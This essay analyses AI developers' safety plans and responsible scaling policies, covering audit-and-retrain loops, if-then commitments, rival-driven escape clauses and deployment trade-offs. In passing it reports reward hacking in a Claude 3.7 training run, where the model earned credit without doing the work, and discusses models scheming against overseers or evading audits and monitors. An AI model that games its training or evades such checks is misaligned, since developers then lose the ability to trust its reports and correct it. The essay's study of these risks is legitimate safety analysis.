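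In the second chapter, a company whose model could cause extremely severe harm if deployed carelessly decides how to release it based on how much the company trusts its safeguards. If the company is "justifiably very confident", it should release the model to the public. If it is less certain, it may still have reason to release the model to heavily vetted partners or under especially demanding monitoring. This passage has a decision-maker, two options and a fact that would change the choice, but it has no measure of confidence and doesn't cover what rivals are doing. It also omits the case in which the company is too unsure even for a limited release.

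Bowman dealt with that case under a separate goal, preparing to pause. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, the company would stop developing and deploying new frontier models if it could not make them safe, with no guarantee of when it could resume. He warned that a pause might threaten the company's survival, and he wanted it to prepare so that its finances and morale could recover. Since the policy already specified when to pause, he did not ask whether pausing would lower the overall risk if other companies continued.

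He left open how to resolve the conflict between the welfare of AI systems and other goals. He wanted concessions in proportion to the moral stakes, provided that they did not undermine safety or burden the company so much that it became irrelevant. One commenter feared that Anthropic would spend too much on AI welfare, fall behind less scrupulous competitors and so make a catastrophe more likely. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggested spending perhaps 2.5 percent of resources on it, unless outside pressure required more. His figure is a guess, but a company needs some figure to set a budget, and a list of goals doesn't provide one.

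### A last chapter without goals

Bowman put no goals in the third chapter "because we hope not to have any". He expected that by then governments would be heavily involved and the company would have made its most important decisions. If it still had major decisions to make, he thought it should help place them with institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

Greenblatt objected that the plan has no clear exit. He wanted Bowman to describe the situation in which the company's work is done and argue that it is acceptable, so that readers could judge whether the earlier steps lead there. As he understood it, Bowman's exit was to solve alignment perfectly and hand over to the government. He feared that the default next step would then be to build vastly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He also thought a government might adopt whatever plan people in the field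 had already written, because officials would ask those people for help.

His own exit is to pause at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to on hard questions. He wanted the pause to last more than three years before competition forced anyone to build something much smarter. The developer would use large amounts of AI labour to gain this time, for instance by improving the methods countries use to verify agreements.

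Another commenter then set out the argument for continuing, without endorsing it. If a careful company has human-level AI, others have it too or soon will, and most of them will be less careful. One of them will probably do something disastrous, and human-level AI is not powerful enough to prevent this. The careful company must therefore build superhuman AI first. Greenblatt replied that the US government and its allies could forbid everyone to build such systems, and that human-level AI would help win support for a ban and make it cheaper to enforce. He put the risk from human-level systems at about 25 percent if developers made only a token effort at safety. He thought more effort would reduce this, but not to an acceptable level. The other commenter doubted that the government would be able and willing to enforce a worldwide ban within five years.

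This exchange is a better example of reasoning through a decision than anything in the post above it. The two commenters compared two options and recognized that the choice depends on whether one believes governments could enforce a ban.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Bowman had assumed success at the hardest step. He compared the three chapters to a joke business plan in which the middle step is a row of question marks and the last step is profit. He granted that a developer who carried out Bowman's plan would be in a vastly better position than one who did not. The objection applies most clearly to the end of the second chapter, which Bowman warned might come abruptly. By then, he wrote, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment or a closely related problem. If the developer has only half solved it, the only fallback is the pause.

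Wei Dai, who often writes about AI risk, complained that the list ignores the race between developers. He also saw no reason in the list to expect that companies or governments that control obedient AI would use it well.

Much of this criticism concerns things Bowman did not claim to offer. He presented the list as a personal view, not a commitment, and described the goals as topics to cover "when setting our more detailed plans at each stage". Such a list can leave choices open. Greenblatt's objection still stands, because planners who do not know what outcome they want cannot tell which goals matter most.

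### Ranking goals under a deadline

Hobbhahn found Bowman's checklist and Karnofsky's list from the 2022 nearcast insufficient "for the magnitude of the stakes", though he acknowledged that neither man had meant to write an extensive plan. He then imagined a company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out his plan if it causes no more than three months of delay.

This is a nearcast with a tighter time limit, since Magma had at least six months. The limit also removes most of the deployment decision before the planning starts, because a company that refuses to wait longer than three months cannot choose six months of safety work, however unlikely a rival is to deploy first.

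Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must keep its weights and research secrets secure, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on it. He assumed that there would be no major scientific breakthroughs or treaties and that no company would be willing to stop racing.

He sorted the work into two layers. The first contains security and safeguards against misaligned models. The safeguards combine monitoring, restrictions and testing, and their order of importance depends on whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning. The second layer contains work he considered important but less pressing, including better training methods, basic research, openness about the company's plans and a safety-first culture. A company that cannot do everything can use the layers to decide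 what to drop. He put basic research in the second layer, for instance, because he thought it too risky a bet with only two or three years left.

Hobbhahn had based this ranking on the claim that a plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. One reader doubted that omitting a single safeguard would make so much difference if the others worked. Hobbhahn agreed, and replaced the claim with a much weaker one, that the risk would be higher than he was willing to take. The correction matters because a company can weigh a safeguard against a month of delay only if it knows roughly how much risk each would remove.

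Hobbhahn recognised that his own plan lacks a comparison of results and conditions for changing course. A better plan, he wrote, would state where the risk comes from, how large it is, how much the developer will spend to reduce it and how much risk it will accept. He proposed an exercise in which planners fix a safety budget and a level of risk, then estimate what each feasible action would achieve, even if they have to guess. He also wanted consistency, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay for some of his safeguards. He thought leaders should agree on "what evidence they would need to see to pause any further development".

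Some readers wanted a plan for other decision-makers. One pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time, and so had left out work that might make them react. A government-centred plan would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, preparations for emergencies, and policy proposals ready for when officials become worried. It would also cover what the trailing companies could do if one company gained an insurmountable lead. They could merge with the leader and assist it, or join an effort to make governments take the danger seriously, even if that required sacrifices. The reader did not choose between these options.

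Another reader asked how safe AI at one company would stop someone else from building unsafe AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, so the reader estimated that a leading developer might have a lead of about nine weeks. If that is right, even the three-month delay that Hobbhahn's imagined company would accept is longer than its lead.

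### Auditing and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman expected that developers would not understand alignment well enough, in the time available, to know in advance whether a training method would work. He proposed that they build many largely independent ways to detect a misaligned model, and correct it when one of them raises an alarm. For an early AGI system, the procedure has seven steps:

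1. Start with a base model.
2. Train it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it several times along the way, using many methods in parallel.
4. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the likely cause.
5. Go back as far in the training as necessary and try again, using what the diagnosis revealed.
6. Repeat until the system appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment seems intractable.
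7. Release the system gradually and keep monitoring it. If substantial warning signs appear, return to step 4.

The developer's next step depends on what it finds, which is rarely true of a goal list. The diagnosis in step 4 matters because the developer wants to fix the cause of the trouble, not just hide its first symptoms. Sometimes that might only require removing a batch of badly labelled data from the training set. But if the warning sign suggests that models have learned to evade the audits, the developer should not simply retrain, because another clean audit would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

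Anthropic had already gone through a small version of this. Tests on partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 showed reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning that the model found ways to earn credit without properly doing the work. The company adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and then released the model. Bowman explained in a note that the company had judged it "worth releasing on net". He did not give the harms and benefits behind this judgment, or say what a further delay would have achieved.

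Bowman reasoned much more fully about research priorities. A developer could seek a deep understanding of alignment or invest in detecting and correcting failures. Deep understanding might take many years, and nobody can count on having that long, given competition, weak regulation and the benefits of early systems. Bowman argued that building and testing bumpers is an easier way to reach whatever level of confidence a developer wants before deployment, even though it largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. He also explained when the strategy would stop working. For example, a system much better than humans at reasoning about AI safety might evade the audits in ways that no human tester had imagined. His argument has all five elements of a walk-through, but the decision is about what to research.

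Rivals play little part in the loop. Bowman thought it prudent to investigate more warning signs, and in more depth, if the developer has reasonable assurance that others "aren't already taking much greater risks". He also conceded that each correction might be slow and expensive, in which case the plan can succeed only if competition and regulation allow enough time. He did not say what a developer should do if there isn't enough time.

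It is also unclear when the developer should stop repeating the loop. Every round favours models that pass the audits, and some of these may pass by evading them. Bowman thought a developer with excellent versions of all his bumpers could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, while an unlucky one with only two or three might fail after a handful of rounds. He added that the severity of the problem depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

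A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a developer has six independent audits, each of which misses half of all misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. Together they miss one misaligned model in 64. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about two attempts on average to get a model that passes all six audits, and that model has a 1.5 percent chance of being misaligned. If 99 percent of attempts produce a misaligned model, it will take about 39 attempts on average, and the model that passes has a 61 percent chance of being misaligned.

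The developer does not know how often its training goes wrong, but the number of failures is strong evidence, so a clean audit that would be reassuring on the second attempt should be worrying on the fortieth. Bowman's instruction to change plans after repeated, consistent failures is a partial stopping rule, but he did not say how many failures should trigger the change or what the new plan should be. He also recommended adding new bumpers late in a long process, which helps because the earlier rounds have not selected for models that evade them.

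### Assumptions without a deployment decision

Shah and colleagues were more explicit than Bowman or Hobbhahn about the premises of their plan. They had in mind AI that performs at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They made five assumptions about how it will arrive:

- Developers will keep using broadly the present methods.
- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
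- The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.
- Capabilities will not jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort.

The authors assumed that powerful AI might arrive soon, so they favoured measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training process over theoretical approaches that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also expected no large jumps in capability, so they thought it reasonable to prepare for the next few generations of models and defer the risks of superintelligence until there is more evidence about it.

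They also explained what would change the plan. If progress with present methods stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a different method takes over, they will have to fundamentally rethink the plan. As in Bowman's essay, the reasoning about research comes close to a full walk-through, because it sets out options, gives reasons for choosing between them and identifies evidence that would overturn the choice.

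They described a procedure for approving a system for deployment. To guard against misuse, the developer tests whether a model has the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. If it does not, special safeguards are unnecessary. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted users, and has a team try to break them. A safety case then has to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". They gave no figure for "tolerably low" and left it to society to decide which harms count as severe.

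Like the safety case in the invented decision, this procedure assesses deployment without estimating what would happen if the company waited. The authors noted that restraint by one company may achieve little if an incautious rival races ahead, and that criminals can switch to a less secure system if only some developers adopt safeguards. They put such questions outside the paper's scope, while calling governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. They described the result as "a roadmap rather than a solution". That limit is reasonable for a technical paper, but the company's leaders would need another source of advice on when to deploy.

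### The list and the loop in the invented decision

In the invented decision, the risk is 4 percent if the developer deploys now, 2 percent if it deploys after six more months of work, and 6 percent if the rival deploys first. Waiting is safer if q, the chance that the rival deploys first, is below 50 percent.

Some goals on Bowman's list support one decision here and some support the other, whatever the value of q. His rule about confidence is more helpful. A developer that sees a 4 percent chance of catastrophe can hardly be "justifiably very confident", so the rule points towards a limited release to vetted partners, an option the original example did not include.

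Suppose the limited release carries a 3 percent risk. If it settles the outcome just as a public release would, it is always better than a public release, and the developer should wait only if q is below 25 percent. But if the rival can still deploy first, the limited release adds its own risk without removing the risk from the rival, and waiting would be safer. The developer therefore needs to know whether a limited release would prevent the rival from deploying first. Bowman did not discuss this.

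The loop does respond to new evidence, though only about the developer's own system. Suppose the system has a 4 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the developer audits it before deciding. The audit flags half of all dangerous systems, but also 40 percent of safe ones. If it flags this system, the risk of deploying rises to about 5 percent, and if it doesn't, the risk falls to about 3.4 percent. Retraining takes six months and produces a new system with a 2 percent risk, whatever the audit of the old one found.

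A developer that follows the loop deploys after a clean result and retrains after a warning. Comparing the risks leads to the same decisions if q is between 34 and 74 percent. Below 34 percent, the developer should keep working even after a clean result, because the rival is unlikely to use the time. Above 74 percent, it should deploy despite a warning, if it can trust its estimate of the rival's risk.

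With a good enough audit, the developer could make this decision without knowing anything about its rival's schedule. If the audit flags 75 percent of dangerous systems and only 10 percent of safe ones, a warning raises the risk to about 24 percent and a clean result lowers it to about 1.1 percent. Following the loop is then correct for every value of q, since a 24 percent risk is worse than anything the rival might do and a 1.1 percent risk is lower than the retrained system's.

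## If-then commitments and what they leave undecided

A developer that audits a finished system has to respond to the results when it may badly want to release the system. With an if-then commitment, it instead decides beforehand and makes its decision public. The developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a stated capability, and to delay deployment or further development until those safeguards are ready.

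Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI systems. He explained it to a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Sixteen companies had announced that they would have similar frameworks in place by early 2025.

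### From a tripwire to a pause

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make a given weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that advised users as well as a human expert would greatly increase the number who could try. The "if" in his example is a tripwire capability, which a model has if it can guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggested that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent, and imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

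The "then" requires the developer to ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot ensure both should neither deploy the model nor store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once it saw signs that a model was approaching the tripwire.

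The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that is too dangerous. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. Most tests in use are much cheaper, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly is probably not a capable adviser, but a good score is only weak evidence that it is. Developers can therefore leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near. They also have to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, because poor prompting can make it look less capable than it is.

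### One rule from trigger to consequence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, has a rule of this kind. Its threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule works as follows:

1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if its performance has improved as much as it would with four times the computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated.
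2. If so, Anthropic tests it fully. It uses versions without safety training, because an attacker might bypass that training, and forecasts how much the results could improve before the next round.
3. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.
4. The model then needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3. They must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from most thieves, though not from state programmes that specifically target the company.
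5. If Anthropic cannot put these safeguards in place immediately, it may use simpler interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses.
6. If the interim measures are inadequate too, Anthropic withdraws the model, or deletes the weights if the problem is security. It also pauses training of any model at least as capable until it meets the security standard.

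Step 3 requires Anthropic to act if it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is strong enough to rule out the danger. If they decide to proceed, they report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Like a decision walk-through, the rule names the decision-makers, the evidence they must gather and the action that follows. It does not compare results, although Anthropic wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it set these standards. None of the six steps involves asking what rivals will do during a pause.

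The other two companies' commitments differed in firmness. According to the Carnegie essay, OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. If a safeguard was not ready, Google could pause or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

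### Karnofsky's reasons

In 2022 Karnofsky imagined an international agency, IAIA, that would use its judgment rather than follow a formal list of triggers and responses. In his 2024 essay he gives several reasons for wanting rules, but he does not discuss that earlier preference.

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can support the same rule. Those who think it will come soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off can expect the company to pay for little more than tests. A rule also gives test designers a definite question to answer and helps a company schedule its safety work. If a company expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years, for example, it knows its security has to be ready by then. And when several companies try out such rules, regulators can learn which ones work before making them compulsory.

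These reasons concern a harder political situation than the one in the nearcast. There, Karnofsky had assumed that Magma and IAIA were well-intentioned and trusted each other, which made it easier to favour relying on their judgment. In 2024 he was writing about real companies, and he did not expect voluntary promises to stop them from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulation stricter than anything they would impose on themselves.

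Karnofsky explained in great detail how his example rule would work, but left out the comparison of benefits and harms that would justify adopting it. He wrote that whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on the specifics of the risk, and asked readers to assume provisionally that some version of the rule would do more good than harm.

### Why a developer might bind itself

The main problem that rules are meant to solve is what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best in advance but the planner no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes. For example, a government may announce that it will never pay ransoms, to discourage kidnappers, and then want to pay once kidnappers hold a hostage. Similarly, an AI developer may sincerely intend to wait if its rivals are slow, and then find reasons to believe they are fast once it has a finished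 system and impatient investors.

The invented decision can show when a rule helps. Deploying now carries a 4 percent risk, while waiting carries 2.8 percent if the rival is slow (a 20 percent chance of deploying first) and 5.2 percent if it is fast (an 80 percent chance). A developer with good judgment waits only if the rival is slow. A biased developer always convinces itself that the rival is close, and deploys. A developer bound by a strict rule against releasing any system with more than a 3 percent risk always waits. The average risks depend on how common each situation is:

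| How the developer decides | Rival slow in 3 cases out of 4 | Rival fast in 3 cases out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgment | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Biased judgment | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Strict rule | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Good judgment gives the best result in both columns. If the developer cannot trust its own judgment, the strict rule is better when rivals are usually slow and worse when they are usually fast. People who agree that companies are biased can therefore still disagree about strict rules because they have different views of the competition.

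Outsiders can also check a rule more easily than a judgment. They can check whether a company ran the required tests and installed the required safeguards without knowing how it estimates its rivals' progress. In *The Checklist*, Bowman wanted commitments specific enough for a demanding version of this check, which he called the LeCun Test after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe. In the test, another leading developer adopts Anthropic's policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a visible and accountable way.

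Bowman compared this to cybersecurity standards, which give some protection even to an organisation that doubts anyone will attack it. A decision walk-through would give much less protection to a doubtful developer, because an executive who thinks the company's own system poses negligible risk will see no reason to wait, however slow the rival is.

Anthropic's 2024 policy only partly passes the LeCun Test. A sceptical executive would have to run the tests, but would also decide whether the results were reassuring enough. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company no longer fixed its tests in advance and left the decision to a chief executive with a huge incentive to deploy. The reader is right about the incentive but overstates the case in calling the new version "almost maximally flexible", since the policy still specified a threshold,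 a burden of proof and a pause.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint about OpenAI in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They analysed which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or discourages, and concluded that it does not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk.

Making a policy more specific also has drawbacks. Bowman warned that a developer that writes detailed commitments too early may misjudge which work is important and spend its time on "needless costly busywork". Overly strict commitments could trigger a clearly unwarranted pause, which would be expensive and damage the developer's credibility.

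### Why the rule may be wrong

Every threshold is partly a guess about what will turn out to be dangerous. Karnofsky described the work on if-then commitments as experimenting and prototyping, and thought that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in a year or two. Anthropic's revisions support his view. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 the company decided that these capabilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards.

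The 2023 policy had also set a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic replaced it with informal forecasts because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Weeks before the 2024 revision, Bowman had described designing such margins as guesswork.

A developer can also cross a threshold without learning much about the danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave Anthropic's weapons threshold as an example. In May 2025 the company turned on its Level 3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, yet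 late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

An even more basic objection is that a rule about the developer's own model doesn't account for inaction risk. This is why the strict rule does so badly in the invented decision when rivals are usually fast. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that responsible developers might keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, though he added that most other ways of reducing AI risk have the same weakness.

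### Clauses about reckless rivals

Karnofsky's remedy was an escape clause that would let a developer abandon its commitments under certain conditions. It is a marginal-risk clause because it lets the developer ask how much danger it would add to a world its rivals have already made dangerous. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023, but said a developer invoking it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

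OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models. The company summarised the new version's marginal-risk clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025). The conditions vary considerably between the published texts:

| Text | When the developer may relax | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's suggestion, 2024 | An actor outside the commitments is "close to building more capable models than ours" | The suggested wording has no further conditions |
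| Anthropic, October 2024 (in a footnote) | Another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make the case to the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective" |
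| Anthropic, February 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and the company's case for proceeding rests partly on risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | Analyse rivals, benefits and its own efforts to win regulation; get approval from the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role |

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company published it. The clause is cautious in one respect, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Karnofsky's version and Anthropic's 2024 footnote apply earlier, when a rival is close to building one. In the invented decision, the first deployment settles everything, so OpenAI's clause would apply too late to affect what the developer does and would lead to the same result as the strict rule.

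Outside that simple example, systems released later also matter, and so does OpenAI's condition about overall risk. Suppose a rival has released a model that gives novices good advice on making weapons. A second model with the same ability may add little danger, because anyone who wants the advice can already get it. Misaligned systems are different, since each might cause a catastrophe by itself. If the rival's system carries a 6 percent risk and the developer's system independently carries 4 percent, the two together carry about 9.8 percent. The developer still adds nearly as much risk as it would alone, so the rival's recklessness does not excuse the added risk.

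An earlier trigger would solve the timing problem but bring back the biased judgment that the rule was meant to restrain. Suppose the developer may deploy whenever it judges that the rival is probably about to. If nobody checks the claim, a biased developer will always make it, and the average risk returns to 4 percent. Suppose instead that a board reviews each claim and approves all the correct ones. If rivals are slow in three cases out of four, the earlier trigger does better than the strict rule only if the board rejects more than two thirds of the false claims. Anthropic's 2026 requirement for approval by the board and the Trust could provide this check if they have their own information about rivals and are willing to refuse.

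### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. The 2024 footnote had allowed an exception, however. Anthropic withdrew the commitment because the overall risk depends on all developers. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

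The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its protections against misuse for weapons at least as strong as its existing Level 3 measures. For more capable models, it describes the safety arguments that every leading developer should have to make, but says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone.

Two of Anthropic's remaining commitments can require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines mainly by their effect on AI research. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes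 it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

These commitments correspond to two quantities in the invented decision. The first applies when the rival is very unlikely to deploy soon, so the developer loses little by waiting. The second applies when the rival's system is about as safe as the developer's would be after more work. If the rival's system carries only a 2 percent risk, waiting leads to a 2 percent risk whoever deploys first, so the developer should clearly wait.

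There is a large gap between the two. If the rival is slow but its system carries a 6 percent risk, waiting is the safer choice. Yet the developer would have neither clear evidence of a safe lead nor strong evidence of careful rivals, so it would have no duty to delay. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it was unsure. Under the 2026 policy, the commitments to delay do not apply if Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

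### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets ambitious but achievable goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has missed it. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will press teams across the company to do safety work that commercial priorities would otherwise displace.

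A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and how well the company's safeguards work. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The company must admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution to the risk relatively small.

This requirement brings the policy closer to a decision walk-through. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must describe what it knows about rivals and how that affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. But the policy does not explicitly require an estimate of what would happen if the company waited, so a report could comply without comparing deployment with, say, a six-month delay.

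Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company might pause in situations its commitments do not cover. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in situations outside its commitments. That covers the gap in the invented decision, but the policy gives no test for when considering a pause should lead to one.

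Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated research in April and July. One difficulty was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. The company decided that it would not, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

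### The dispute over the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and advocated the 2026 revision. He thought the old rules had worked best when their targets were ambitious but achievable. The rules had helped Anthropic make its models much more resistant to attempts to extract advice on weapons, work that required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. But he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

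Karnofsky thought the rules for more capable models worked much less well. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protection against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the bad incentive this created. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

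Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he had written a private document about them. But he had very little confidence that he could turn those circumstances into a good rule, because so much would depend on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing. In the conditions of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to encourage its competitors. He also thought a leading company can argue more credibly for everyone to slow down than one that has fallen behind.

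Here Karnofsky has returned to his 2022 preference for judgment, with published risk assessments as a check on it. A decision walk-through should include the circumstances that would change his choice, but he has kept them private.

Many commenters on Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Another said that people had made career decisions believing the company would pause if the danger passed a threshold. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what. He also pointed out that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and had relied on commitments leading to regulation, not on a voluntary pause.

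The record partly supports both sides. Karnofsky's 2024 essay and Anthropic's 2024 policy both contain an escape clause. But Anthropic put its clause in a footnote, while at the start of the policy it described the document as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In 2026, even Anthropic described the old commitment as applying regardless of what other developers did, so it is understandable that others had read it that way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the revision as a question of whether people can trust the company's commitments.

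Other critics disputed the reasoning about rivals. One commenter argued that only a company's actions make it cautious, so a company that moves as fast as a reckless rival is no longer cautious. Another objected that Karnofsky treated political will as fixed, when Anthropic could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. The second objection also applies to the invented decision, because a developer that persuades governments to restrain its rival makes waiting safer.

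The change also showed that binding commitments don't solve time inconsistency if a company can rewrite them when they become burdensome. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers follow the rules they would have written several years ago, before they became used to the capabilities of current models. In the post's example, a rule from 2020 would have required developers to pause if a model appeared deceptive or misaligned, which the post argues has already happened. This approach would counter the habit of moving a threshold as models approach it, but it would also preserve old mistakes, such as Anthropic's first threshold for self-replication.

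Regulation could bind a company more firmly. One commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that the European Union's Code of Practice already requires developers to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The commenter added that developers judge this using methods like those in their own frameworks, so a company that loosens its framework may also loosen what the Code requires of it.

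## Playbooks and scenarios that still follow a developer from choice to choice

Karnofsky did not publish his views on when Anthropic should pause, but other writers have said publicly when they think a developer should race, slow down or give up. The most detailed accounts come from researchers writing in their own names or for a small nonprofit.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, posted *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* in January 2025, the same month Hobbhahn asked for short-timeline plans. Clymer reused Magma, the fictional developer from the 2022 nearcasts, and gave it the single objective of minimising risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by people, even if that requires dangerous actions. He called the plan a "rough-and-ready playbook" and distinguished it from a frontier safety framework, because he did not intend anyone to enforce it or a company to justify its actions with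 it.

### Where Magma could end up

Clymer assumed that Magma would have AI that outperforms the best human experts in less than three years. He began with the situations in which Magma's staff would lose most of their influence, because the company's own planning can stop there. He described three:

- **AI systems replace Magma's researchers.** Magma does not have to build a safe superhuman system itself. It needs an AI researcher that would finish the job as well as people would have. The AI must be as trustworthy as the human developers and the institutions that hold them accountable. It must also match them in every ability that matters for safety, including wisdom.
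- **Developers agree on a long pause.** Clymer preferred this to any other outcome, if anyone can achieve it.
- **Magma gives up its lead.** If it does not automate its research and its competitors keep going, Magma can slow down alone and let them overtake it. Clymer called this self-destruction. It might free resources for safety, reduce the pressure on the companies in front and make Magma's warnings more credible, because Magma would have paid a high price to give them.

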